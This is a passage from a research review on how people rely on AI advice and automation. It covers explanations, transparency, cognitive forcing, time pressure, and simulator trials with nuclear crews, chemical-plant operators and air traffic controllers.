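Later tests, including the word-puzzle experiment by Benk and Miller, have been less encouraging. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework* (2024), people saw the evidence only if they asked for it. They made little use of it, and their decisions did not significantly improve. Many people seem not to ask for evidence when it is optional, as with optional transparency.

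Results for other forms of explanation are less consistent. Mishra and colleagues cite an experiment in which rankings of inputs led people to accept more right advice but not more wrong advice. Warren and colleagues cite studies of fact-checking in which examples and highlighted inputs did little to help people judge claims, and others in which such explanations led people to follow demonstrably wrong advice. None of these recent experiments tested if-then rules or counterfactuals. Readers can check whether a rule's conditions hold, so a rule might help them notice that an adviser has misread the situation, though it would be less likely to help them notice that the adviser has correctly applied a bad rule.

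### Making people think first

Another approach, cognitive forcing, requires people to decide or think before they can accept a recommendation, for example by committing to their own answer first or waiting for the AI's. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) traces the idea to checklists in aviation and "diagnostic time-outs" in medicine, in which doctors pause to consider alternatives.

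Buçinca and colleagues (2021) found that cognitive forcing measures reduced overreliance more than explanations did. People found the most effective measures the most frustrating and cumbersome. Later results are mixed. According to *AI Watchdog* (2026), three kinds of forcing failed to reduce bias from AI advice among 373 people judging the risk of violence by psychiatric patients. Forcing was particularly ineffective for people who don't enjoy effortful thinking, who may be the ones it is meant to help. Also, a fall in overreliance may only reflect a stricter threshold for accepting AI advice.

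Telling people to be careful is less effective than increasing transparency. *Calibrating Reliance on Automated Advice* (2025) used the vehicle task and added feedback that, when people's trust seemed inappropriate, told them to take their time and check the display. The feedback did not improve accuracy, but higher transparency did.

Forcing looks most practical in utility planning, where engineers have time for it. An engineer planning tomorrow's power flows could record a preferred plan before opening the tool's suggestions. This would also keep the engineer in practice and give the utility a record of how the tool changed the plan.

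### Why the results conflict

Part of the disagreement comes from how well people could do the task themselves. In the 2024 vehicle experiment, students had a sensitivity of about 1.8 even with low transparency. In the used-car experiment, people without reasons or separate verdicts accepted 68% of right advice and 56% of wrong advice, a sensitivity of about 0.3. With both additions, it was about 0.4, so they could still barely tell good advice from bad. Accepting all the advice would have given them 75% correct answers, while no group averaged more than 67%. Raees and Papangelis would call accepting everything compliance rather than appropriate reliance, because it involves no judgement about individual recommendations.

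The explanations also differed in whether they could expose an error. A student could check the adviser's working against the map, but a buyer who read that a car's mileage justified its price had nothing on the screen to check this against. Vasconcelos and colleagues (2023) tested this idea in five studies with 731 people, also summarised in *AI Watchdog*. They found that explanations reduced overreliance only when checking the answer took less effort than solving the problem, as the theory of verification cost predicts. But the vehicle experiments show that exposing an error isn't enough. Even with low transparency, most students could find errors by doing the calculation themselves, and those who missed them seem to have kept missing them when the display made them easier to see.

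How often the adviser is right can reverse a result too. In the used-car experiment, the separate verdicts raised acceptance of right advice by 4.9 percentage points and acceptance of wrong advice by 6.1. Their effect on accuracy was therefore

0.75 × 4.9 − 0.25 × 6.1 = 2.2 percentage points

If the adviser had been right only half the time and people had behaved the same way, accuracy would have fallen by 0.6 points. With an adviser that was right about 55% of the time, accuracy would not have changed. If accepting a wrong action did ten times as much harm as rejecting a right one, the separate verdicts would be worth showing only when the adviser was right more than about 93% of the time. Two laboratories could therefore test the same display on equally careful people and reach opposite conclusions if their advisers differed in accuracy.

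Studies also differ in what they compare explanations with. Mishra and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which AI assistance improved performance, but adding explanations to the AI's predictions did not improve it further. Sargent and colleagues found a large benefit when they compared more transparency with less, and many of the systems they covered supervised vehicles or machinery, where there is more to display than a prediction. Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) set a harder test by comparing people and AI working together with whichever did better alone. Across 106 experiments, the combination did worse on average. When either the person or the AI was clearly better, adding the other often made the joint result worse, so the average doesn't mean that people would have been better off without the AI.

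This last comparison is of limited use to a utility that must keep a person in charge. In practice, such a utility chooses between two displays for the same tool, so experiments that compare displays are more relevant.

### How far students and online workers can stand in for operators

Like an operator checking a calculation, students in the vehicle experiments knew the rules of the task, could see everything they needed, and had a right answer to find. But they had only the information on the screen. An operator may also know that a certain meter often sticks, and could reject a recommendation even if its displayed reasons look perfect. Experiments with students probably understate how often operators would catch errors that the display doesn't reveal.

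Students may also get less from a new display than people who use it every day. In the second 2025 experiment on choosing transparency, the high level made no difference to sensitivity in the first 50 missions, but it did in the last 50. An operator who uses a display for years has much longer to learn what to look for. Tatasciore and colleagues point out that experts in more realistic tasks have also generally performed better with transparency. However, those experts were often supervising automation and stepping in when necessary, rather than responding to one proposal after another.

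Other differences make the laboratory results too optimistic. The students had one task and no alarms or telephone calls. In most of the experiments they also learned after each mission whether the adviser had been right, whereas an operator may never find out whether a rejected recommendation would have worked. The online workers who opened every document had agreed to spend about half an hour doing little else.

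The percentages therefore don't predict well what would happen in a control room, but the comparisons between displays are more likely to carry over when they depend on something novices and experts share, such as the effort of redoing a calculation. The difference in error rates is the hardest to correct for. Advisers in these experiments were wrong on 10% to 50% of decisions, while a tool in service might be wrong on 1%. At that rate, a student completing 200 missions would see about two wrong recommendations, too few to measure how often they accept them. An operator might go for weeks without seeing one, and would have much less reason than the student to keep checking for errors.

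## Experiments on explanations under time pressure

In most of the laboratory experiments described so far, people had about as long as they needed. Operators often don't, and an explanation that helps someone with time to study it may be useless to someone in a hurry. A paper in the *Proceedings of the 2nd Workshop on Advancing Artificial Intelligence through Theory of Mind* (2026) describes models in which pressure depends on how the time available compares with the time the task requires, so a deadline doesn't always create pressure. Ten minutes is plenty for running one simulation but very little for restoring power to a city. An explanation takes time to read but may make checking quicker, so it can either increase or reduce the pressure.

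### Twenty-five seconds or twelve

The most direct test is Tatasciore and Loft's (2024) *Can increased automation transparency mitigate the effects of time pressure on automation use?* They used their laboratory's usual vehicle task, with 25 seconds for each decision under low time pressure and 12 seconds under high. The 12-second limit was tight, since correct decisions in the laboratory's other 2024 experiment took about 11 seconds on average, and many of them presumably took more than 12.

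With 13 seconds less to decide, people used the advice less accurately and reported a higher workload. A fuller, more transparent display improved accuracy and raised ratings of trust and usability, but it did not reduce the harm done by the shorter time limit.

This may be because transparency and time affect different decisions. Tatasciore and colleagues later noted that transparency in this experiment mainly helped people accept correct advice. According to a summary in *The Impact of Time Constraints on Moral Decision-Making During Human-AI Interaction* (Salatino, Prével and colleagues, 2025), the shorter limit made people worse at catching the adviser's errors. A display can therefore raise average accuracy without helping people catch the errors they are more likely to miss under a short deadline.

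Tatasciore and colleagues reported in 2025 that transparency does not seem to offset the disadvantage of having other work to do at the same time either. An emergency in a control room tends to bring both time pressure and other work.

### Advice before or after the person's own answer

Swaroop, Gajos and colleagues (2024), in *Accuracy-Time Tradeoffs in AI-Assisted Decision Making under Time Pressure*, asked whether the timing of the advice matters. Their online participants played doctors treating sick aliens. Each alien had a list of symptoms and its own set of if-then rules, which the participant worked through to choose a medicine. Two medicines could treat the alien, but the one that treated more of its symptoms scored a full point and the other scored half.

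In one experiment, an AI recommended the best medicine 60% of the time, the second-best 20% of the time and a wrong one 20% of the time. It gave a one-line reason that people could check against the rules. People could easily accept the second-best advice because it passed a quick check. Grid operators could similarly accept a tool's recommendation that clears an overload but disturbs the grid more than necessary.

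One group had no advice. Another saw the advice together with the puzzle, and a third saw it only after giving an answer, which they could then change. A fourth group got a random mix of these three conditions. Two on-screen timers created the time pressure. One covered the whole session, and the other tracked the recommended 60 seconds per puzzle and turned red when that time ran out, though people could still answer.

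In the first experiment, 159 people worked four five-minute shifts, with timers on in alternate shifts. People kept working fast after the timers were removed, which made the shifts with and without timers harder to compare. In the second experiment, 316 people worked a single 20-minute shift, either with timers throughout or without any. In the table, each arrow goes from the number without timers to the number with them. Overreliance here includes accepting second-best advice.

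| Experiment | Advice | Accuracy | Seconds per puzzle | Overreliance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 58% → 59% | 63 → 41 | |
| 1 | Before own answer | 74% → 72% | 48 → 39 | 51% → 56% |
| 1 | After own answer | 75% → 75% | 65 → 56 | 37% → 42% |
| 1 | Mixed | 70% → 65% | 61 → 44 | 59% → 65% |
| 2 | None | 66% → 51% | 86 → 44 | |
| 2 | Before own answer | 77% → 74% | 76 → 41 | 41% → 59% |
| 2 | After own answer | 79% → 76% | 79 → 55 | 36% → 44% |
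| 2 | Mixed | 73% → 73% | 76 → 54 | 50% → 44% |

In the second experiment, overreliance rose by 18 percentage points under time pressure when advice came first. The five-point rise in the first experiment could be due to chance. Since 40% of the advice was wrong or second-best, the 18-point rise means people accepted such advice in about seven more of every 100 puzzles. Accuracy fell by only three points, partly because second-best answers still earned half a point. A utility that looked only at accuracy and speed would conclude that showing advice first had worked very well.

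People had some reason to rely on the AI, which scored 70% alone. In the second experiment, people without advice scored 66% without time pressure and 51% with it. By Fok and Weld's strategy-graded standard, some of the extra overreliance was a sensible response to having less time. But unaided accuracy did not fall in the first experiment, and the groups without advice were only half the size of the others.

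A person's tendency to overrely was fairly stable. Swaroop and colleagues split participants into a more overreliant half and a less overreliant half, and the half a person fell into during the first ten minutes predicted their half in the last ten, with or without timers. Personality questionnaires predicted overreliance only weakly. In the first experiment, behaviour in an opening shift without timers did not predict who would overrely later. A utility may therefore learn little about which operators overrely on a tool in a crisis by watching them on a quiet day. Stability over 20 minutes also doesn't show that the tendency would last for months, or that training couldn't change it.

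### When pressure reduces reliance

Time pressure can make people less likely to follow advice. In *How Time Pressure in Different Phases of Decision-Making Influences Human-AI Collaboration*, Cao, Gomez and Huang (2023) had people answer first and then see the AI's suggestion. They separately varied how long people could study the problem and how long they had to make a final decision after seeing the suggestion. Cutting the study time had different effects in different tasks. But people with less time for the final decision were less likely to follow the AI, and they generally kept their first answers.

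On this evidence, an operator who works out a plan and then opens the tool with a minute left will probably keep their own plan, even if the tool's is better. The same time pressure could lead a colleague who saw the tool's recommendation first to rely on it too much.

The results from pathology are different again. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), 28 participants estimated the share of tumour cells in tissue images. The researchers measured how far the AI's figure pulled people's estimates, from 0 for no movement to 1 for complete agreement. Time pressure raised the average from 0.48 to 0.54. At those averages, someone whose own estimate was 40% when the AI's was 60% would settle on about 49.6% without time pressure and about 50.8% with it. The shift is small, and moving towards advice is not an error if the advice is good. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024), apparently an earlier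 report of the same experiment, adds that people's confidence barely changed under time pressure, from 3.65 to 3.63 out of 5.

Salatino and colleagues tested 36 military cadets and officers, who had 15 or 4 seconds to decide whether a drone should attack. The researchers expected time pressure to increase overreliance on the AI, but they analysed how often participants attacked, not how often they followed wrong advice. Neither the time limit nor the AI had a reported effect on the number of attacks. Participants felt less responsible for their decisions when they had the AI and when they had less time. On a scale from −100 to 100, the average rating was 75 without the AI and 69 with it, and 73 with 15 seconds and 71 with 4 seconds. The differences are small, but they matter for jobs in which the operator stays accountable for actions a tool proposed.

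Some researchers nevertheless treat it as settled that time pressure increases reliance. *Offloading Score* (2026) uses this assumption to validate a new measure of reliance on AI coding tools. Twenty people had one hour to build a web application and another 20 had four hours, and a valid measure was expected to give the one-hour group higher scores. The findings of Cao and colleagues make that assumption doubtful for tools that give advice after a person has already answered.

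### What people stop doing when they hurry

Anchoring could explain both Cao's results and Swaroop's. People start from the first answer they meet, whether the AI's or their own, and adjusting away from it takes effort. When time is short they stop adjusting sooner, so they end up too close to that first answer. Swaroop and colleagues cite earlier work in which giving people more time reduced their anchoring on an AI's recommendation. But anchoring doesn't explain everything, because in their second experiment overreliance also rose, from 36% to 44%, among people who had given their own answer first.

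Time pressure may also narrow attention, so that people look at less of the evidence. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, gave 45 novices either 5 or 10 seconds to look for a gun or knife in an X-ray image of a bag. After a brief glimpse of the whole image, people could see only a small window of it at a time, which they moved with the mouse, so the study could directly measure how much of the image they looked at. In half of the trials, an automated aid that was right 85% of the time indicated whether the bag held a threat.

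People given 5 seconds detected threats less well, and they uncovered less of the image when the bag was safe. Safe bags need the longest search, because a person who finds a knife can stop looking. An operator in a hurry may similarly confirm that an action clears the overloaded line without checking whether it overloads another.

The aid made performance worse overall, which Rieger and colleagues attributed to its moderate reliability. The aid also gave no reasons, so the study can't show how an explanation would have affected performance. Rieger and Manzey (2020) ran two further luggage experiments with time limits of 4.5 and 9 seconds. According to Salatino and colleagues, time pressure affected performance with or without an aid, and people agreed with many of the aid's errors.

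A third possibility is that people don't read the explanation. Tatasciore and Loft concluded that time pressure can affect how people process highly transparent information, which would explain why the extra detail didn't protect them. Even without a tight limit, students who could choose the fuller display usually didn't open it. But a wrong acceptance looks the same in the data whether someone skipped the explanation, misread it, or read it and agreed. Tatasciore and colleagues suggested in 2025 that researchers use eye-tracking or hide information until people uncover it, as the luggage study did.

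### What two remedies cost

The evidence is poor that shortening explanations helps operators who don't have time to read them. People used advice less accurately with Tatasciore and Loft's shorter, low-transparency display than with the fuller one. Without a tight time limit, the fuller display also didn't slow people down.

Short explanations haven't prevented overreliance either. In the alien puzzles, the AI gave a one-line reason, and hurried people who saw it with the recommendation still accepted 59% of the poor advice. They took 41 seconds per puzzle, compared with 44 seconds for people with no advice, so reading the reason added no measurable time overall. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (Patton, Wickens and colleagues, 2023), people had to identify a hostile ship among six with the help of an aid that highlighted the most likely one. The aid made them faster and more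 accurate, but adding an explanation of why it chose that ship did not improve their performance.

The time needed to check the recommendation matters, regardless of how long the explanation is. In the earlier example of when to check, a check was worthwhile if it took less than three minutes. If an emergency makes each minute of delay twice as harmful, the limit falls to a minute and a half. A two-minute check is then no longer worthwhile, however clearly the explanation describes it. A utility can time such checks with the people who will use the display, much as van de Merwe, Mallam and colleagues (2024) did with ship navigators in *The Influence of Agent Transparency and Complexity on Situation Awareness*.

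Asking for the operator's own judgement first, a form of cognitive forcing, has better support. Among hurried people in the second alien experiment, overreliance was 44% when they gave their own judgement first, compared with 59% when advice came first. However, answering first slowed people more when they were hurried. In that experiment, it took 14 seconds longer per puzzle with timers, an increase of about a third, but only three seconds longer without them. In the first experiment, it took 17 seconds longer.

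A delay of 14 seconds per puzzle adds up to 1,400 seconds over 100 puzzles and avoids about six bad acceptances, which is nearly four minutes for each one avoided. If only 1% of the advice had been poor and people had behaved the same way, avoiding each bad acceptance would have taken more than two and a half hours. That could still be worthwhile if the error would black out a city, but much of the delay would hold up recommendations that were right and urgent.

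Mastrianni and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same experiment. They suggest that showing the recommendation first may balance accuracy and time better, because decisions were faster and about as accurate. This follows only if accepting a bad action is not much worse than rejecting a good one.

Swaroop and colleagues suggest withholding advice until people have given a first answer, but only where this helps most. On hard puzzles under time pressure, people who tended to overrely on advice scored 55% when it came first and 70% when they answered first. The others did about equally well either way and were faster with advice first. This analysis was exploratory. To find out which operators overrely on advice, a utility would need to show them many wrong recommendations, probably in a training simulator.

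Working out an answer before seeing the tool's advice would also take longer in a control room. Even without time pressure or advice, people took less than a minute and a half per alien puzzle on average, whereas an operator might need eight minutes of a 15-minute limit to work out a plan. If little time then remains to consider the advice, Cao's results suggest that the operator will ignore it. It might be enough to ask only for the main problem and the first action the operator would consider. This would take seconds, but none of these experiments tested it.

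### A countdown and a changing plant

In most of these experiments, the problem did not change during the time allowed. The right medicine for an alien was the same after 50 seconds as after five, and everything needed to find it was on the screen. Participants could see how long they had, and a mistake on one puzzle did not make the next one harder. An operator, by contrast, often has to estimate the deadline, which may move as demand changes or another line fails. Waiting can also be useful in a plant, because a second reading may show that the first was false.

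Some experiments come a little closer to real control work. In the task used by Patton and colleagues, the ships kept moving, and people had to act to find out which one was hostile. In *Effects of Time Pressure*, Boussemart, Donmez and colleagues changed the time requirements towards the end of a simulated mission, so people had to revise work already under way. Neither task has the interacting equipment of a power grid or chemical plant.

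Laboratory participants also have less to lose than operators, and it isn't clear which way this biases the results. People in *Raising the Stakes* (2025) took longer over decisions when the stakes were higher, but they also deferred more to the AI when it was wrong, though this second difference was only a trend. If it holds up, it would be unwise to assume that real danger will make operators check more carefully.

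A correct explanation can also go out of date as the plant changes. In the earlier power-line example, moving 100 MW between generators would cut the flow from 540 MW to 490 MW, below the limit of 500 MW. Suppose that rising demand adds 5 MW to the line every minute. An operator who spends three minutes checking the recommendation will approve it when the line carries 555 MW, and the action will leave it at 505 MW, still overloaded. The display would need to show when the tool calculated its figures, and that the action is enough only while the line carries 550 MW or less.

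## Simulator trials in nuclear and chemical plants

In a plant simulator, the process keeps changing while the operator reads, checks and decides. Full-scope simulators reproduce a whole plant and its control room, so licensed crews can work in them much as they do on shift. Smaller simulators reproduce part of this, and researchers can run trials in them with students.

### Visible automation in a nuclear control room

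Skraaning and Jamieson (2019), in *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle*, reported three experiments in which licensed crews ran a full-scope simulated nuclear plant. In the first two, the displays made visible the automation that governs individual pieces of equipment:

- interlocks, which block an action until certain conditions hold
- control loops, which keep a value such as a tank's level steady
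- limitations, which hold the plant back as it nears a limit
- protections, which shut equipment down to prevent damage
- automatic programs, which run a fixed sequence, such as starting a pump.

Crews performed better with this information in the first two experiments. In the third, automation carried out procedures for the crew and separate displays showed what it was doing, but crews did not perform better with the displays. Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about assuming that transparency helps with automation that acts as an agent, doing a job the crew would otherwise do.

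The component displays probably help because they show why equipment has not responded. Suppose an operator orders a valve to open and it stays shut. The valve may be broken, or an interlock may be blocking it, and the two can look the same on an ordinary display. With a note beside the valve, such as "blocked until pump B is running", the operator can tell which it is. The note is short, concerns equipment the operator is already looking at, and can be checked with a glance at pump B. It also stays useful when another system gives bad advice, because an operator who takes over still needs to know which equipment will respond.

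### Competing explanations for the third experiment

The displays may have given crews too much to look at. In their 2020 report, Skraaning and colleagues cite the same article for a 2009 experiment at the Halden laboratory in Norway, in which visible automation overloaded operators and distracted them from their main tasks. This was presumably the third experiment, since the other two found benefits. If overload was the cause, the remedy would be to show less information, or to show it only when the automation departs from what the crew expects.

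The location of the information may also have mattered. The procedure automation had its own displays, so crews had to look away from the plant to read about it. If location did matter, the same information might help when shown beside the equipment the automation was operating.

The crews may also have had little to learn, because their training on procedures probably let them predict most of what the automation would do next. If so, the result applies less to a trained model that proposes something unfamiliar, because the operator then has no written procedure to compare it with.

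Another possible cause, following Bainbridge's argument about supervisors, is that the crews lost track of the plant because they were no longer doing the steps themselves. If so, the remedy would be to leave some steps to the crew.

The third experiment can't show which of these is right, because the kind of automation and the kind of display changed together. It may also have missed a real benefit. A crew works as a unit, so each data point requires several licensed people, and a moderate effect can easily go undetected. A better test would keep the procedure automation the same and vary only where its information appeared and how much was shown.

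Skraaning and colleagues concluded that nothing can yet replace realistic testing of such displays. Jamieson and Skraaning, in an exchange with other researchers about how to study automation, similarly prefer prototypes and experiments in complex settings to "models of questionable predictive value". A crew taking over from procedure automation that has gone wrong may therefore need more than a display of its activity. They would at least need to know which steps the automation had completed and what state it had left the plant in.

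### An AI aid in a formaldehyde plant

Researchers from Italy, Ireland, Denmark and Austria built a simulated plant that makes formaldehyde from methanol, with 80 alarms, some of them irrelevant. *Exploring the Influence of Human System Interfaces* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) describes the full experiment. The researchers divided 92 participants, mostly master's students in chemical engineering, into four groups. Each participant worked alone after 30 to 45 minutes of training on the plant and its procedures.

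| Group | Procedures | Alarms coloured by priority | AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Paper | No | No |
| 2 | Paper | Yes | No |
| 3 | On screen | Yes | No |
| 4 | On screen | Yes | Yes |

Each participant dealt with three faults. In the first, the automatic pressure control for the methanol tank failed, and the participant had to set the nitrogen flow by hand. In the second, the nitrogen supply failed, and the participant had to switch to a backup and slow a pump while the backup started. In the third, a temperature control failed, and the participant had to keep the reactor from overheating while a colleague went out to repair it.

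The aid detected faults by looking for readings that did not belong together. For readings e₁ to eₙ, it calculated

conflict = log [P(e₁) × ... × P(eₙ) / P(e₁ and ... and eₙ)]

The conflict is positive when the readings are less likely to occur together than they would be if unrelated. In an invented example, automatic mode is on 95% of the time and the nitrogen flow is low 5% of the time, but the two coincide only 0.1% of the time. The conflict is then the natural logarithm of (0.95 × 0.05) / 0.001, or about 3.9. The aid then searched for a fault, such as a failed control valve, that would explain the combination.

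The aid chose an action by forecasting the next ten minutes in one-minute steps and comparing the expected costs of the possible outcomes. It priced a tank explosion at about $1 million. For the first fault, it recommended switching to manual and setting the nitrogen flow between 4 and 7 cubic metres an hour. A second model, trained by reinforcement learning, narrowed this to 5.6. If the second model's figure had fallen outside the range, the aid would have shown only the range. The participant saw the suspected fault, its possible consequences and a short list of actions.

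### Faster action, but not clearly less work

*Enhancing Control Room Operator Decision Making* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2024) studied 48 people, comparing those who had only on-screen procedures with those who also had the aid. The times below are averages in seconds.

| Fault | First action, without aid | First action, with aid | Main correction, without aid | Main correction, with aid |
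|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pressure control | 276 | 107 | 339 | 259 |
| Nitrogen supply | 267 | 63 | 361 | 155 |
| Temperature control | 190 | 117 | 788 | 680 |

People with the aid took their first action reliably sooner on the first two faults and made the main correction reliably sooner on the second fault. The other differences could be due to chance. The groups' overall performance did not differ on the third fault, which was the most complex.

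In *Analyzing Operator States and the Impact of AI-Enhanced Decision Support*, Abbas, Amazu and colleagues (2024) found that people with the decision aid were faster, had fewer alarms, and set the controls closer to the values in the operating manual. However, the consequences for the plant, such as a shutdown or an overheated reactor, were nearly the same in both groups, so there is little sign that the aid made the outcome safer.

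The trial also can't show how much of the gain came from the explanation. The aid could identify a fault before any alarm sounded, so its users got an earlier warning as well as a diagnosis and a recommended setting. A fairer test of the explanation would give both groups the same warning and recommendation.

Mietkiewicz and colleagues concluded that the aid reduced workload, but the evidence for this is thin. Overall scores on a standard workload questionnaire did not differ between the groups. People with the aid were less frustrated and had somewhat lower heart rates, but the heart-rate difference was borderline and came from only 31 people. The heart-rate analysis also did not adjust for differences between individuals. *Physiological Impact Assessment of Decision Support Systems on Control Room Operators* (Mietkiewicz, Abbas and colleagues, 2025) later returned to such data with a statistical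 method that can adjust for these differences.

### The trade-off with situation awareness

The researchers measured situation awareness in two ways. After each fault, participants rated their own grasp of the situation, and these ratings did not differ reliably between the groups. During each fault, the researchers asked three questions aloud and scored the answers from 1 to 5. Abbas and colleagues state in their summary that awareness rose, but in their own comparison of the groups, people with the aid scored lower overall on these questions.

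Mietkiewicz and colleagues suggest that people with the aid relied on it too much, and that those who worked through the procedures took longer but understood the situation better. The eye-tracking data partly fit this explanation, since people with the aid looked more at its suggestions and less at the procedures.

One problem with the comparison is that, according to Amazu and colleagues, the first two questions were different for people with the aid. They were asked what the aid's suggestion was about and whether it was clear what they should do and why, while the others had to say which alarm to check first and why it had sounded. A lower score could partly reflect the different questions. The researchers who scored the answers also almost certainly knew who had the aid.

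The third question was the same for everyone. After acting, participants had to say what would now change in the plant, and why. People with the aid did reliably worse on this question too, so the different wording can't account for the whole drop. This question is also the most important one for an operator who may have to take over, because someone who doesn't know what should happen next will be slow to notice when it doesn't.

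However, Abbas and colleagues found that, among people who had the aid, those who followed it more closely tended to have higher awareness scores, as did those who found it easier to understand. If people were simply relying on the aid instead of thinking, we would expect the closest followers to score worst. These correlations are only weak evidence because they come from about two dozen people and a great many comparisons. They may mean that people who understood the plant could also see why the advice was right.

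Mietkiewicz and colleagues recommend that operators use the aid only when there is no time for the ordinary procedures. This would keep operators in practice at diagnosing faults, but they would use the aid mainly in emergencies, with little experience of when it goes wrong. Practice with the aid in a training simulator would reduce that problem.

They also suggest a "what if" display, which their model could supply because it already forecasts the next ten minutes. For the first fault, it might read: "Tank pressure should be back above 101,200 Pa within four minutes. If it isn't, suspect the nitrogen supply." This would give the operator the answer to the third question and a sign that the aid's diagnosis was wrong. The researchers have not tested whether the display would restore awareness.

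### What people did with the advice

Results varied widely among people with the aid. For the first fault, their first-action times had a standard deviation of 131 seconds, compared with 46 seconds for people without it. Some evidently acted almost at once, while others gained little. Observations in *Lessons Learnt From Human-In-Loop Experimental Scenarios* (Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues, 2024) may explain this variation. Several participants did not notice the aid's suggestion straight away, some skipped important steps in it, and many preferred the on-screen procedures. Some turned to the aid only when they realised they had no time to follow a procedure in full.

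The aid gave a shortened version of the procedures, and people who tried to follow both sometimes thought the two conflicted. They then tended to stop using the aid. A utility would normally want operators to check a recommendation against the procedure, so the display needs to make that check easy, for example by showing which procedure step each recommended action comes from and which steps the aid left out.

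Participants also departed from recommended actions because they could not tell whether those actions were working. The written procedures sometimes did not specify how long to wait for an effect, and people under time pressure were tempted to do something else. Operators need to know how soon to expect a result, because an accurate explanation of why an action is right would not prevent this on its own.

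People felt better supported when alarm colours showed priority. On the first fault, people with paper procedures rated their help in telling alarms apart at 4.4 out of 5 with priority colours and 2.8 when every alarm was white. The gap was similar or wider on the other two faults. People with white alarms were also slower to act and sometimes found the critical alarm by trial and error. Priorities did not solve every problem. During the third fault, a supervisor told participants to concentrate on the reactor alarm, and none of them did so exclusively.

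The format of the procedures mattered less. People gave paper and on-screen versions similar ratings for support. On the second fault, people with paper procedures and coloured alarms rated their procedures 4.6, reliably higher than the 4.0 from people with the aid. However, some people with the aid had not used the procedures they were rating.

### What the two settings imply for taking over

The nuclear trials and the formaldehyde trial differ in almost every respect that matters to a utility.

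| | Nuclear, single components | Nuclear, procedure automation | Formaldehyde, AI aid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | Licensed crews | Licensed crews | Individuals, mostly students |
| Role of automation | Governs equipment | Carries out procedure steps | Recommends actions and settings |
| What the trial varied | Visibility of the automation | Visibility of the automation | Presence of the aid |
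| Main result | Better performance | No such benefit | Faster action, lower awareness scores |
| If the automation is wrong | Operator can see what is blocking or moving equipment | Showing its activity may not be enough | Operator may be slow to see that an action has failed |

The last row is mostly inference. In the formaldehyde trial, the researchers treated the aid's recommendations as optimal, so nobody had to detect a bad one. They also built the aid around the same three faults they tested. Abbas and colleagues report that people who departed from the advice recovered more slowly, as one would expect if the advice was right. If it had been wrong, departing from it could have saved the plant. One participant who mostly ignored the aid and failed still rated it highly for trust, perhaps having concluded that following it would have worked.

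The average time saved is a poor guide to whether such an aid is safe. For the nitrogen fault, operators made the main correction 207 seconds earlier with the aid. If the aid were wrong once in 20 times, that one error would have to delay the correction by 19 × 207 = 3,933 seconds, or more than an hour, to cancel out the time saved the other 19 times. But each test lasted only 15 to 18 minutes, so operators could fail every time the aid was wrong and the average would still show time saved. A trial should report how often people recover before the plant reaches its limit, separately for right and wrong advice.

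Some results from students may carry over to licensed staff. The US nuclear regulator, the NRC, ran three large experiments on common control-room tasks with novices, then confirmed the findings with formerly licensed operators on a full-scope simulator. *Novices as models of expert operators* describes the approach as "equal but different", because the students did simplified versions of the tasks. This is reasonable support for using students to study how people find a reading or respond to an alarm, but weaker support for studying how they judge advice, which depends on knowing the plant. Abbas and colleagues noticed that participants who knew the industry better tended to prefer the procedures to the aid. If licensed operators do the same, an aid may speed them up less and reduce their awareness less.

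Crews may also behave differently from individuals. A colleague who has not read the recommendation may notice something the person following it has missed, or each may assume the other has checked. The formaldehyde trial can't show which is more likely.

### Faults that the automation has not noticed

More recently, researchers have begun to study what happens when automation fails. Amazu, Mietkiewicz and colleagues (2025), in *Managing the unexpected*, examine whether data on operators' behaviour can help predict correct responses to alarms. Abbas and colleagues had already predicted participants' success or failure with 95.8% accuracy from records of the process and of their actions at the controls. They propose that a support system could use such predictions to step in when someone is likely to fail. That could help an overloaded operator, but it would be risky if the operator had departed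 from the system's advice because the system had made a mistake.

Researchers at Idaho National Laboratory have been developing software that diagnoses faults and recommends responses but does not carry them out. They have also been developing computer-based procedures that keep the operator's place and check that the operator has the right component. Skraaning and colleagues note that it is still unclear how much operators need to know about the logic behind these tools.

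*Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning, 2024) describes a series of experiments on automation failure that the Halden researchers have planned, running to 2026. Operators work alone on a simulated small reactor, which makes the trials cheaper than those with full crews but means that operators have no colleagues to help them. The experiments concentrate on failures in which each automatic system may be working as designed. For example, two systems may work against each other, or one may keep running without detecting that a component has failed, and hide the failure by compensating for it. The two Boeing 737 MAX accidents, in which software responded as designed to false sensor readings, were failures of this kind.

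Such failures are especially hard to explain, because a display that relies on the automation's own information can't show a fault the automation hasn't detected. As with the leaking tank described earlier, the operator might learn more from seeing how much the automation is adjusting the controls to hold a value steady, or from an instrument the automation doesn't use. The Halden experiments are also meant to test ways of helping operators cope with these failures.

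## Simulator trials with air traffic controllers, ship navigators and pilots

Air traffic controllers often have only a few minutes to separate two aircraft on converging courses, and there is usually more than one safe way to do it. Controllers may differ in which aircraft they turn and how much distance they leave between the two. Researchers have therefore used air traffic control to study conformance, which is how closely an automated solution matches how the operator would have solved the problem.

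### Controllers who rejected their own solutions

Westin, Borst and Hilburn (2013), in *Mismatches Between Automation and Human Strategies*, gave 16 professional air traffic controllers advice that supposedly came from automation. Some of it was a disguised replay of the controller's own earlier solution. Controllers accepted the replays more often than other advice, agreed with them more and responded to them faster.

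Even so, the controllers rejected 61 of the 256 replays, or 24%, according to TU Delft's *MUFASA 2*, a summary of the follow-up project. Users might therefore reject about a quarter of the advice from a tool that copied them perfectly. The controllers may have been inconsistent, distrusted anything they thought a machine had produced, or disliked how the display showed the solution. Westin, Borst and Hilburn tried to separate these explanations in *An Empirical Investigation Into Three Underlying Factors*, using simulations with 14 controllers. Data from a later project, MAHALO, support the explanation that controllers are inconsistent. When controllers solved the same conflict six times, most varied which aircraft they turned, which way they turned it, and how much distance they left.

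### The MAHALO trials

MAHALO, a European research project, varied conformance and transparency in the same trials. *Personalized and transparent AI support for ATC conflict detection and resolution*, by Westin, Borst and colleagues, describes simulations with 34 controllers in Italy and Sweden. The researchers excluded two people because of faulty data, leaving 18 controllers in Italy, who averaged about 21 years' experience, and 14 in Sweden, who averaged about 17.

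Each controller first solved 36 conflicts by hand. Four to six weeks later, the same controllers supervised an AI agent that handled routine traffic and recommended a turn when two aircraft were in conflict. The advice came from one of three models:
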